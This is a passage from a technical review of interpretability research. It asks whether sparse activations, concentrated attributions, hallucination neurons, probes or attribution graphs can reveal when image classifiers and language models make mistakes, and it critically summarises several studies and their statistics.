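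The maps did reveal one fault, a classifier's reliance on backgrounds. Adebayo and colleagues trained the classifier on birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto a bamboo forest. It could then tell empty skies from empty forests with 97 percent accuracy, and the maps correctly attributed much of its predictions to the background.

Attribution maps were less useful for finding mislabeled training images. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of the same image from two models, one trained with the correct label for that image and one with the wrong label. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the maps scored between 0.73 and 0.99 for every attribution method. The study compared training labels, so it doesn't show that maps of correct and incorrect predictions look alike.

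Maps from guided backpropagation and several related methods hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights in a network's later layers with random ones. A concentration score based on such a map could therefore look normal even though the network no longer worked.

To test unfamiliar inputs, Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures of clothing to a model trained on clothing and to models trained on other images. The attribution maps often looked similar, but for most methods their pixel rankings were almost unrelated. With integrated gradients, for example, maps from the clothing model and a digit model had a visual similarity of 0.69 and a rank correlation of about zero. A numerical score might therefore detect differences that people miss, though the study didn't test concentration.

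They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and decide whether to recommend dog-breed classifiers for sale. The participants saw the images, the predicted labels and the maps. They rejected most of the faulty models, but mainly because the labels were wrong. When a model relied on the background, most said the maps highlighted unexpected parts of the image, yet some still recommended the model.

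Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found that even shifting a model's attributions to the right parts of an image doesn't reliably improve the model. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, they trained models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays taken from the front or the back. In the training data, 90 percent of the patients with pneumonia were X-rayed from one direction, and in the test data 90 percent were X-rayed from the other. A model that relied on the direction would therefore do worse than guessing on the test data.

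They tried several ways to make the models use the regions experts had marked as relevant. ActDiff trains a network to respond the same way when the pixels outside those regions are shuffled. GradMask penalizes large gradients with respect to those outside pixels. The AUROC in the table measures how well a model separates patients with pneumonia from those without it. Overlap, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how closely the pixels with the highest integrated-gradients attributions match the marked regions.

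| Training | AUROC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.08 |

ActDiff improved the diagnoses the most, although the overlap between its attributions and the marked regions fell. GradMask increased the overlap but produced a model no better than guessing. On artificial images with a simple planted shortcut, however, better overlap went with better performance. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the real X-rays may contain misleading features inside the marked regions too, which an attribution map can't separate from useful ones because it shows only location. They compared whole models, so their results don't show whether the location of attributions could help identify one model's mistakes.

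### Weak features in confident mistakes

The contributions of internal features help find image classifiers' mistakes. In *FAST*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied how to order unlabeled test images so that people check the most likely mistakes first. The usual approach puts the images with the least certain predictions first, but this misses mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

Their features are single neurons or filters. To rank the features for a class, they collect training images of that class that the model labels correctly with high confidence. They then switch off one feature at a time and measure the average drop in the probability of that class.

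In the two networks examined closely, the top-ranked features mattered to both confident correct answers and confident mistakes. The lowest-ranked features hardly mattered to the correct answers but could contribute much more to the mistakes. Part of this difference comes from the ranking, which puts features last because they contributed little to correct answers. Another plausible cause is that an image that the model misclassifies may lack some of the usual evidence for the predicted class, and features that are normally irrelevant can compensate.

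FAST uses this difference to lower the model's confidence in its mistakes. It switches off the lowest-ranked few percent of features for the predicted class, recalculates the probabilities and puts the least certain predictions first. Suppose a correct answer and a mistake both have a score of 4, which gives each a confidence of 0.98 in a two-class model. Weak features supply 0.1 of the correct answer's score and 1.5 of the mistake's. Without those features, the scores fall to 3.9 and 2.5. Confidence stays at 0.98 for the correct answer but drops to 0.92 for the mistake.

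Chen and colleagues score each ordering by how early the mistakes appear. With $n$ images and $m$ mistakes at positions $r_1,\dots,r_m$, the score is

$$1-\frac{\sum_i r_i}{nm}+\frac{1}{2n}$$

If a classifier mislabels two of ten images and they rank first and fourth, the score is 80 percent. The best possible ordering, with the two ranked first and second, scores 90 percent, and a random ordering averages 50 percent. The table gives averages over eight image classifiers.

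| How the method orders the images | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50.5% | 49.9% |
| By how many neurons they activate | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| By the model's probabilities | 83.0% | 71.2% |
| By the probabilities after switching off random features | 82.3% | 71.2% |
| By the probabilities after FAST | 85.4% | 73.6% |

FAST beat the unmodified probabilities by about 2.5 points. Switching off random features didn't help, and choosing features by average activation or by how often they were active worked less well than choosing them by contribution. The best share to switch off was usually between 3 and 10 percent. Beyond that, FAST began to remove features that correct answers depended on. It worked best in a late layer, and in earlier layers it sometimes made the ordering worse.

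Ranking clean images by how many neurons they activated, from most to fewest, was worse than random ordering at putting mistakes first in seven of the eight classifiers. Images that activated fewer neurons were therefore somewhat more likely to be misclassified. This links errors to sparse activations, but it doesn't establish a link to concentrated attributions.

FAST's results don't show which direction that second link runs either. In the example, the mistake's extra 1.5 could come from fifteen weak features that add 0.1 each or from one that adds 1.5. FAST would lower the confidence equally in both cases, but the attributions would be much more concentrated in the second. Chen and colleagues measured which features contribute to mistakes, and this may be more informative than how many do.

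None of these studies measures how concentrated each prediction's attributions are across an image classifier's hidden units and then compares correct predictions with incorrect ones. The closest result is from Collins and colleagues, who found that ImageNet classes that depended on fewer directions had higher accuracy, but they compared classes rather than individual predictions. Running Chen and colleagues' ablations on each test image, instead of averaging them over a class, would provide the missing attributions. This would take 4,096 ablations per image in the largest layer they used.

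Such a study would need to compare predictions with similar confidence, because the model's probabilities already find many mistakes at almost no cost.

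## Sparse activity in language models: hard questions and wrong answers

Two studies of language models seem to conflict on whether sparse activity suggests a wrong answer or a correct one. One found that a model's activity becomes more concentrated on harder questions, which models get wrong more often. The other found that correct answers use fewer neurons than wrong ones.

### Harder questions and sparser hidden states

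Before a language model writes the first word of its answer, its final layer produces a vector of numbers for the last token of the prompt. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, measured how concentrated the activity is in this vector, which they call the last hidden state. Their main measure, Top-k Energy, squares every coordinate $h_i$ and calculates the share of the total that comes from the largest $k$ percent:

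$$S_{\text{Top-}k}(h)=\frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}_k}h_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}h_i^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\mathcal{T}_k$ is the set of coordinates with the largest absolute values. If one coordinate is 3 and nine others are 1, the Top-10% Energy is 9/18, or 50 percent.

Jin and colleagues measured only activation sparsity, not attribution concentration. The largest coordinate may have no effect on the answer, like the grass unit in the toy classifier. Attributions would be easy to calculate at this point in the network, because the score of each possible next token is a weighted sum of the final coordinates, with fixed weights.

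They varied difficulty in four ways:

| Kind of difficulty | What changed |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | The difficulty rating of a math problem |
| Answer choices | The number of options, from 10 to 15 to 20 |
| Conflicting knowledge | Whether a passage contradicted what the model had learned in training |
| Context length | The amount of background text, from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens |

In all four cases, the last hidden state was sparser on average when the task was harder. For example, contradictory passages raised the Top-10% Energy of Qwen2.5-3B by about 0.05.

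Difficulty may not be the only cause of sparse activity. In another test, Jin and colleagues put a short text before a simple question, such as what color mangoes are on the inside. The Top-10% Energy of Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 0.67 after a true sentence on a related subject, 0.69 after a false one and 0.82 after a single random word. A random word doesn't obviously make the question harder than a false sentence does, so the measure may partly reflect how unusual the text is.

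In the math results, difficulty correlated much more strongly with sparsity across groups of problems than across single problems. MATH-500 has 500 problems in five difficulty levels, and with Qwen2.5-7B the correlation between level and each of three sparsity measures was stronger than 0.89. DeepMath-103K has much finer difficulty scores, and there the correlation between difficulty and Top-10% Energy was only 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Difficulty therefore accounted for about 2 and 7 percent of the variation in sparsity, respectively. At layer 8 of the 1.5B model, the correlation was slightly negative.

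For Qwen2.5-7B, the DeepMath results were significant at $p<10^{-117}$, but a p-value this small does not require a strong correlation. With the 10,000 problems in the sample, a correlation of about 0.22 is enough.

A weak effect can produce a correlation near 1 when the correlation is computed from averages. Suppose the average Top-10% Energy rises from 0.50 on level 1 to 0.54 on level 5, in steps of 0.01, while individual problems within each level vary with a standard deviation of 0.10. The correlation between level and average energy is 1, but the correlation across individual problems is 0.14. If the values within each level follow a bell curve, Top-10% Energy separates level 5 from level 1 problems with an AUROC of 0.61.

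Jin and colleagues warn that the effect is "noisy on individual examples" and becomes clear only across a dataset. They also report that accuracy on MATH-500 fell as sparsity rose, with a correlation of −0.915 for Top-10% Energy. This correlation, too, is a trend across difficulty levels, so it doesn't show that sparsity can detect individual mistakes.

They did find one use for the sparsity of single prompts. Their method picks worked examples with similar sparsity and subject matter to show the model before each problem. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6 percent of the 500 problems in MATH-500, compared with 75.2 percent for an existing way of choosing examples, a difference of seven problems.

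### A possible explanation from training

To find out where the pattern comes from, Jin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on invented facts about how pairs of entities relate. The facts were connected by rules, such as "if x has relation 1 to y, and y has relation 2 to z, then x has relation 3 to z." The table gives results for the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, after 2,500 training steps.

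| Facts in the test | Accuracy | Top-10% Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 81% | 45.67% |
| New, from rules with three or more steps | 63% | 45.86% |
| New, from rules with one or two steps | 38% | 46.22% |

The short rules were harder because several answers often fit them. Sparsity rose by only about half a percentage point with difficulty, while accuracy fell by 43 points. In the three smaller models, the hardest facts also produced the sparsest states, but the middle group was no sparser than the easy one.

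Sparsity also changed during training. In a run of 5,000 steps, the Top-5% Energy on a fixed set of training examples rose from 0.275 to about 0.318 by step 1,300, then fell back to 0.278. Accuracy had passed 60 percent by the peak and later settled at about 75 percent. Jin and colleagues suggest that a model first picks out a few useful features, then spreads the information over more of them as it learns the data better. Unfamiliar inputs would benefit less from this later phase, so their hidden states would stay sparser.

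Their mathematical argument for the two phases doesn't fit the experiment well. They attribute the early phase to weight decay, a training penalty that shrinks a network's weights, but the toy models were trained without it. The proof also concerns the average size of the coordinates, which can fall while each coordinate's share of the activity stays the same.

### Correct answers and fewer neurons

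Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, compared different answers to the same question. They scored each neuron in the model's MLPs by its contribution to each token the model wrote. For neuron $i$ in layer $l$ and output token $y$, the contribution is

$$f(i,l,y)=\mathrm{SiLU}\!\left(x^l\cdot g_i^l\right)\left(u_y\cdot o_i^l\right)$$

Here $x^l$ is the vector that enters the MLP and $g_i^l$ holds some of the neuron's input weights. SiLU is a smooth function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The neuron adds a multiple of the vector $o_i^l$ to the hidden state, and $u_y$ holds the weights that turn the final hidden state into a score for token $y$. If the first factor is 2 and the second is 0.3, the neuron's credit is 0.6.

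This attribution is approximate because it leaves out anything later layers do with the neuron's output. The formula also uses only one of the two numbers that are multiplied to give a neuron's activation in these models.

At each token, the roughly 500 neurons with the highest contributions count as activated. The count for a whole response is the number of different neurons activated at least once.

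Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Think write 64 responses to each problem in AIME24, a set of competition math problems from 2024. Correct responses activated substantially fewer neurons than wrong ones. Longer responses can activate more neurons, but the difference remained when the researchers compared responses after the same number of tokens. They suggest that wrong responses activate more neurons because they keep changing strategy.

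Across a set of problems, this difference could simply reflect how hard each problem is, so a better test is to choose among the 64 responses to one problem. The table compares the average accuracy of all 64 with the accuracy of the response that activated the fewest neurons. AIME here combines the 2024 and 2025 problems, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and the last three columns are programming tests.

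| Model and choice | AIME | GPQA | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Think, average | 74.6% | 66.3% | 96.0% | 61.9% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think, fewest neurons | 85.0% | 66.7% | 92.7% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B, average | 70.6% | 58.1% | 92.1% | 58.5% | 83.7% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B, fewest neurons | 75.0% | 61.1% | 90.2% | 59.3% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, average | 51.7% | 59.2% | 90.8% | 34.1% | 75.4% |
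| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, fewest neurons | 61.7% | 60.6% | 91.5% | 31.1% | 75.0% |

Choosing the response with the fewest active neurons beat the average in all six comparisons on math and science, but in only two of the nine on programming. The largest gains were on AIME, where Qwen3-4B-Think improved by about six problems out of 60. Taking the most common final answer did slightly better there, at 86.7 percent, without looking inside the model.

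Chen and colleagues suggest that the link is weaker for programming because a task can have many valid solutions and may require a wider range of knowledge. On some programming tests, choosing the response with the most active neurons worked better than choosing the one with the fewest.

The programming results also depend on when the neurons are counted. In another experiment, the researchers counted them after just 32 tokens and let the model finish only the response with the lowest count, which reduced the number of tokens by about 98 percent. Qwen3-4B-Think still solved 80.0 percent of the AIME problems, and on LiveCodeBench it now beat the average response, 65.9 percent to 58.7 percent. On HumanEval and MBPP, it remained slightly below the average.

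Which neurons a response activates may be more informative than how many. Chen and colleagues also tried comparing each response's activated neurons with those of the responses most similar to it, then choosing the response with the greatest overlap. With full responses from Qwen3-4B-Think, this method matched the fewest-neurons method on AIME and did better on the other four tests, reaching 98.2 percent on HumanEval.

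### Do the two findings conflict?

The measures in these studies can't directly contradict each other. Jin and colleagues measured the hidden state before the model had written anything. All 64 responses to a prompt start from the same hidden state, so they have the same Top-k Energy. Top-k Energy therefore can't identify the wrong answers to a single question any better than guessing.

The neuron count does vary between answers to the same question, but it doesn't measure how concentrated the credit is at each token. About 500 neurons count as activated at every token, however unevenly they share the credit, so the count measures how much the set of activated neurons changes over a response. The table illustrates this with three activated neurons per token.

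| Response | First token | Second token | Third token | Different neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 | 9 |

Both responses use three neurons at a time, but B uses more than twice as many overall.

Both findings could therefore hold for the same model. A hard question might produce a sparse hidden state at the end of the prompt, and a wrong response might then draw on one small group of neurons after another. This is only a possibility, because neither study reports both measures for the same questions.

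Neither study tests whether concentrated attributions signal mistakes. Jin and colleagues measured activity instead of credit. Chen and colleagues calculated credit, but they counted a fixed number of neurons per token, which discarded the distribution of credit. A direct test would compute the effective number of neurons behind the final answer and compare that number between right and wrong answers to the same question. Studies of attribution graphs, which trace the credit for a single output, come closer to this test.

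### Neurons linked to hallucination

Whether a prediction depends on only a few neurons is a separate question from whether a few neurons can be used to detect mistakes. Suppose 1,000 neurons share the credit for every answer almost equally, but one of them always contributes slightly more to wrong answers than to right ones. That neuron could be used to detect mistakes even though no answer has concentrated attributions. A model can also depend on a few critical neurons for almost any text, and those neurons can't be used to tell which of its answers are wrong.

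Research on hallucination neurons looks for a few neurons that can be used to predict a model's mistakes. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a 2025 claim by Gao and colleagues that a tiny set of neurons can be used both to detect hallucinations and to influence them. The team asked Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong. They calculated how much each of the model's 348,160 MLP neurons contributed to its layer's output, then trained a classifier on these contributions to tell the two groups of questions apart. The training penalized the sum of the classifier's absolute weights, which pushed most of them to exactly zero. The few neurons with nonzero weights are called hallucination neurons.

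These neurons detected hallucinations well on two of the three datasets. Nine neurons gave an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, and eight gave 0.974 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people had asked online, four neurons gave only 0.628.

The test compares different questions, so the neurons may reflect how obscure a question is rather than whether a particular answer is wrong. It also excludes questions the model answers correctly only some of the time. A monitor would have to handle these questions, and they are probably harder to classify.

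The main criticism is that the selected neurons aren't unique. If two neurons behave almost identically, the classifier needs only one of them, and small changes in the training data can determine which one it keeps. Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of 22 hallucination neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier hadn't selected.

They also repeated the selection on random resamples of the training data. On average, 45 to 69 percent of the neurons selected in either of two runs were selected in both, depending on the dataset. With a different penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection ranked among the top neurons. No neuron was selected for all three datasets.

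Intervening on the neurons changed accuracy only slightly. Switching off the nine TriviaQA neurons lowered accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2 percent. Doubling the nine neurons' activations lowered it to 49.0 percent. If the neurons simply caused hallucinations, switching them off should have raised accuracy.

Cavus and colleagues present their results as refining the original claim, not refuting it. The neurons can help detect hallucinations, but they are a sample from larger groups that carry much the same information.

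### Value neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for units that predict success before the model starts to answer. They use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of a hidden state, the same kind of unit that Jin and colleagues studied. They trained a small network, called a probe, to estimate from a hidden state how likely the model was to answer correctly. They then removed the coordinates that the probe weighted least. The probe stayed about as accurate with fewer than 1 percent of the coordinates, and they call these remaining coordinates value neurons.

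Across four models and two benchmarks, the value neurons predicted which answers were correct with an average AUROC of 0.67. A probe on a full hidden state scored 0.60, and question length alone scored 0.62. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length did better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. The value neuron results use the best pruning level in each case, so they may be somewhat better than they would be in practice.

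These scores come from the end of the prompt, so they can't separate right from wrong answers to the same question. When Xu and colleagues instead applied the method at the end of a response, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

In a version of Qwen-2.5-7B with extra reasoning training, switching off the top 1 percent of value neurons in layer 5 lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 75.2 to 1.2 percent. Switching off the same number of random coordinates lowered it only to 74.4 percent.

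This doesn't establish that the model uses these coordinates to estimate its chance of answering correctly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the selected coordinates may overlap with those that have massive activations, and zeroing those can ruin a language model for reasons unrelated to confidence. They also note that probes trained on different responses may not select the same coordinates.

Switching off value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy on grade-school math from 93.0 to 52.8 percent, but on two tests of factual recall, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one and fell by 3.0 on the other. These neurons seem to matter more for reasoning than for recalling facts, although this doesn't show that they represent expected success.

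### Overconfidence circuits

A small part of a network can also influence the confidence a model states in words. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked two models with about 3 billion parameters factual questions, then had them rate their confidence from 0 to 99. When a model answered wrongly, the researchers replaced its answer with the correct one and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. They focused on cases where this sharply lowered the model's tendency to report high confidence.

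To measure that tendency, they subtracted the average score of six low numbers, such as 10 and 20, from the average score of six high numbers, such as 80 and 90. They used a version of integrated gradients to estimate how much each connection between attention heads and MLPs contributed to the difference. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the 3,000 connections with the highest estimates were less than 0.6 percent of all connections. Removing them eliminated 75 to 79 percent of the signal on two datasets.

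This attribution is concentrated, but it explains the model's stated confidence, not its answer. Zhao and colleagues found that the circuit responds to whatever answer the model has given, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct, so it doesn't work as a mistake detector.

Adjusting the ten most important heads and MLPs made stated confidence better calibrated. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the best adjustment cut expected calibration error from 0.492 to 0.111 in the Qwen model and from 0.570 to 0.018 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Improvements were smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Moderate adjustments usually worked best, possibly because stronger ones disrupt useful confidence signals. But better calibration doesn't necessarily help separate right answers from wrong ones, and Zhao and colleagues caution that these heads and MLPs are only part of how the models estimate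 confidence.

### Signals spread across many units

Other studies suggest that information about correctness is spread over many units, even when a simple detector can read it. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 language models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The models read correct and incorrect answers instead of writing their own. The answers came from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. A probe then classified each answer as correct or incorrect from the model's hidden state, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97.

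The probe worked best when Cho and colleagues reduced the hidden state to between 2 and 8 dimensions. But even one dimension can depend on many neurons. For example, the average activation of 1,000 neurons is one dimension that depends on all 1,000. When they tested features from sparse autoencoders one at a time, each explained less than 6 percent of the variance.

They also checked whether the probe was simply detecting how sparse the hidden state was, and found a correlation weaker than 0.15. This result is more relevant to wrong answers than the trend across difficulty levels, because TruthfulQA pairs right and wrong answers to the same question. It suggests that sparsity is a poor way to tell right answers from wrong ones, at least when the model hasn't written the answers itself.

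A probe that works on one dataset can fail on another. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored below 0.5, so they tended to rate wrong answers above right ones. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the hidden states did contain information that separates right answers from wrong ones, but in a different direction. Training on several datasets raised the average on the first three to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five larger models.

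Internal signals also aren't always better than asking the model. On three ordinary datasets, Cho and colleagues found that the probability Qwen2-7B gave to an answer being true had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, about as good as their internal measure. On TruthfulQA, where models often rate wrong answers as true, that probability had an AUROC of only 0.48, compared with 0.93 for the internal measure.

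Attention gives similar evidence that the signal is widespread. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measured how narrowly each attention head focuses on earlier tokens. For a head that divides its attention $P$ among $T$ tokens, the score is

$$D=\ln T-H(P)$$

where $H$ is entropy. This equals the logarithm of $T$ divided by the effective number of tokens. A head that could attend to 100 tokens but effectively attends to 10 scores $\ln 10$, or 2.3.

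A probe that combined the scores of all heads in Llama-3.2-3B predicted whether answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.906 on TruthfulQA and 0.835 on TriviaQA. The probe can count narrow attention as evidence of a correct answer in one head and of a wrong answer in another, so these results don't show that narrow attention is generally a good or bad sign. Attention weights also describe only which tokens a head reads from, not how much the head contributes to the answer.

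To test whether a few heads carried the signal, van Dijk removed the most heavily weighted ones from the probe's inputs. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.858 with all the heads and 0.872 without the top 50, so the remaining heads carried enough information to replace those 50. Similarly, many neurons outside the hallucination set behave like the ones inside it. A detector can therefore work with a few units even when many others contain the information it uses.

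## Attribution graphs of right and wrong answers

An attribution graph traces the credit for a language model's output back through the internal features that produced it to the words of the prompt. It shows how much credit each unit gets and how the credited units connect. The most direct support for the hypothesis so far comes from a study of questions answered with retrieved documents, which found that wrong answers had more centralized graphs than right ones. Other researchers have used attribution graphs to detect faulty reasoning steps and, in a few cases, to correct them by changing a single feature.

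### How researchers build the graph

Researchers first replace each of the model's MLPs with a transcoder. It turns the vector $x$ that enters the MLP into a list of feature activations $f$, then uses them to approximate the MLP's output $m$:

$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat m=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The $W$ and $b$ terms are learned weights, and $\sigma$ sets most of the activations to zero. The approximation is never perfect, so *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds the error, $m-\hat m$, to the graph as a separate node. With this node, the substitute still produces the original output.

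The researchers then run the model on one prompt and freeze its attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from that run. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that this makes the model linear around that prompt, so contributions add up. Because the attention patterns are frozen, however, the graph shows what information the attention heads moved but not why they attended to some tokens and not others.

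The contribution of node $i$ to a later node $j$ is

$$w_{ij}=a_i\,v_{\text{in},j}^{\top}\,J_{ij}\,v_{\text{out},i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of node $i$, $v_{\text{out},i}$ is the direction that node adds to the hidden state, $J_{ij}$ describes how the frozen network carries that direction forward, and $v_{\text{in},j}$ is the direction that node $j$ responds to. A backward pass from node $j$ computes all the arrows into that node, and repeating this for every node produces the whole graph.

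The full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it. Suppose a model completes "3 + 5 =" with "8", and four features are involved:

| Feature | Feeds into | Contribution | Share of what that node receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, the sum is 8 | The output | 4.5 | 90% |
| D, the answer has one digit | The output | 0.5 | 10% |
| A, adding 3 and 5 | C | 4 | 80% |
| B, small numbers | C | 1 | 20% |

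C has 90 percent of the influence on the output. A supplies 80 percent of C, so its influence through C is 72 percent. B has 18 percent and D has 10 percent. The four nodes' influences add up to 190 percent because the evidence from A and B is counted again at C. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps the smallest set of nodes that holds 80 percent of the total influence, and the smallest set of arrows that holds 98 percent. In the example, the 80 percent rule keeps only C and A.

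The number of features left after this kind of pruning therefore measures concentration. The fewer features it takes to reach 80 percent, the more concentrated the influence is.

### Centralized graphs behind wrong answers

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt. The model can answer wrongly even when the documents contain the answer. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares attribution graphs to find out why.

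They gave Llama-3 8B Instruct questions from three datasets (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue) that require combining facts from several passages. The model reasoned in writing before it answered, and another language model judged the answers. For each dataset, Guo and colleagues built graphs for 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, then compared them on six measures:

| Measure | What it describes | Graphs of correct answers |
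|---|---|---|
| Longest path | The most arrows one can follow in a row | Longer |
| Average degree | Arrows into and out of a typical node | Higher |
| Density | The share of possible arrows that exist | Higher |
| Disconnected triads | The share of three-node groups with no arrows | Lower |
| Branching triads | The share of three-node groups in which two nodes point to the third | Higher |
| Maximum PageRank | How far one node dominates the flow | Lower |

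Wrong answers had shallower, more fragmented and more centralized graphs. The pattern held on all three datasets, and Guo and colleagues report the same conclusion for a second model, Qwen-3 8B. Correct answers also had a larger share of their active features in the middle layers (roughly 8 to 18), while wrong answers relied more on early layers.

Guo and colleagues start from transcoder features and merge the attributions of all the features at the same token into one node. A centralized graph therefore means that one token dominates, however many features the model uses to process it.

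Maximum PageRank detects nodes where many paths meet, so it also doesn't measure how concentrated the credit is. A node's PageRank is the share of time a random walker spends there. The walker follows a random outgoing arrow 85 percent of the time, and otherwise, or at a dead end, jumps to a random node. If ten tokens feed one intermediate token, which alone feeds the answer, the intermediate token has the highest PageRank, about 0.33. Its PageRank would be the same whether the ten tokens supplied equal evidence or one of them supplied nearly all of it, because each has only one outgoing arrow for the walker to follow.

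### Graph size and the detector's baseline

The PageRanks in a graph with $n$ nodes add up to 1 and average $1/n$, so the maximum tends to be higher in small graphs. Placing two copies of the 12-node example side by side in one graph would halve the maximum to 0.17, although each copy is as centralized as the original. If wrong answers tend to have smaller graphs, perhaps because the model wrote less before answering, they could look more centralized for that reason alone.

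Guo and colleagues don't describe matching the graphs by size or text length. Size would be easy to check from two of their measures, because average degree divided by twice the density equals $n-1$. For example, a graph with an average degree of 24 and a density of 0.12 has 101 nodes. Size alone is unlikely to explain the results, because larger graphs with the same number of arrows per node would be less dense, and the graphs of correct answers were denser.

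The six measures also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six separate findings would be. A difference in the number of arrows could by itself produce differences in density, average degree and disconnected triads (groups of three nodes with no arrows between them), and probably in the longest path. For example, if arrows connect 10 percent of node pairs at random, 73 percent of triads are disconnected, compared with 51 percent if arrows connect 20 percent of pairs.

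The model also gave only one answer to each question, so the graphs might reflect how hard a question is rather than whether the answer is right.

They then trained a detector, a small neural network that reads a graph and predicts whether the answer is correct. For each dataset, they used 500 graphs for training and validation and the other 500 for testing. As a baseline, they showed the model the question, the documents and its reasoning, asked whether its answer was correct, and took whichever of "Yes" and "No" had the higher probability. Averaged over the three datasets, the detector improved accuracy by 11.53 percent over the baseline.

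It isn't clear whether the 11.53 percent gain is in percentage points. Elsewhere in the paper, Guo and colleagues describe a rise in accuracy from 56.5 to 61.6 percent as a 9 percent improvement, which is a relative figure. If the 11.53 percent is also relative, a baseline of 60 percent would rise to 66.9 percent instead of 71.5.

The baseline was also easy to beat. A model that nearly always approves its own answers scores about 50 percent on a balanced test, even if its probability of "Yes" is reliably higher for correct answers. Choosing a better threshold for that probability on the same 500 training examples might have narrowed the gap, as might a detector trained on hidden states or text length. The graph detector could learn directly from graph size, since one of its inputs is a sum over all the nodes. Guo and colleagues don't report how well maximum PageRank does alone, so their results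 don't show that centralization produced the gain.

Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, built graphs that connect the written steps of a model's reasoning rather than its internal units. On graduate-level science questions, a simple length-based baseline predicted whether the final answer was correct with 58 to 66 percent accuracy, depending on the model, and the graphs raised this to between 65 and 71 percent. Structure added information, but much of the signal was available from length. Their detector also associated wrong answers with overloaded steps that merge many lines of reasoning. These steps resemble the hubs that Guo and colleagues found inside the model.

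The rise from 56.5 to 61.6 percent came from changing the model's attention on 667 questions whose documents mixed relevant and irrelevant passages. In the lower layers, Guo and colleagues strengthened attention among the question's tokens and weakened attention to the documents. In the higher layers, they strengthened the question's influence on the answer. For example, when asked which character a singer played in a film, the model gave the singer's name before the change and the character's name afterward. The gain, about 34 questions, supports the view that the model was paying too little attention to the question. The experiment doesn't test whether centralization causes errors, because the change could help without making the graphs less centralized.

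### Checking reasoning one step at a time

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) built a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning, a method they call circuit-based reasoning verification. They trained transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had it solve arithmetic expressions, Boolean expressions (combinations of true and false) and grade-school math word problems from GSM8K. They labeled each step correct or incorrect, and discarded everything after the first incorrect step because it is unclear how to judge a calculation that starts from a wrong number.

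For each pruned graph, they computed three groups of measures. Global measures include the number of features and the probability of the model's top choice for the next token. Node measures include the average and maximum activation and the average influence. Topological measures describe the connections, including their density and whether a few nodes act as hubs. A classifier used all these measures to predict whether the step was wrong.

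The table gives AUROCs for testing on the task in each column. The best other method is the strongest of ten baselines that use the model's output probabilities or hidden states.

| Method | Arithmetic | Boolean logic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best other method | 0.765 | 0.588 | 0.626 |
| Graphs, trained on the same task | 0.925 | 0.759 | 0.702 |
| Graphs, trained on arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.616 | 0.570 |
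| Graphs, trained on Boolean logic | 0.696 | 0.759 | 0.444 |
| Graphs, trained on GSM8K | 0.551 | 0.458 | 0.702 |
| Graphs, trained on all three | 0.905 | 0.652 | 0.706 |
| Graphs from before the step, same task | 0.860 | 0.687 | 0.703 |

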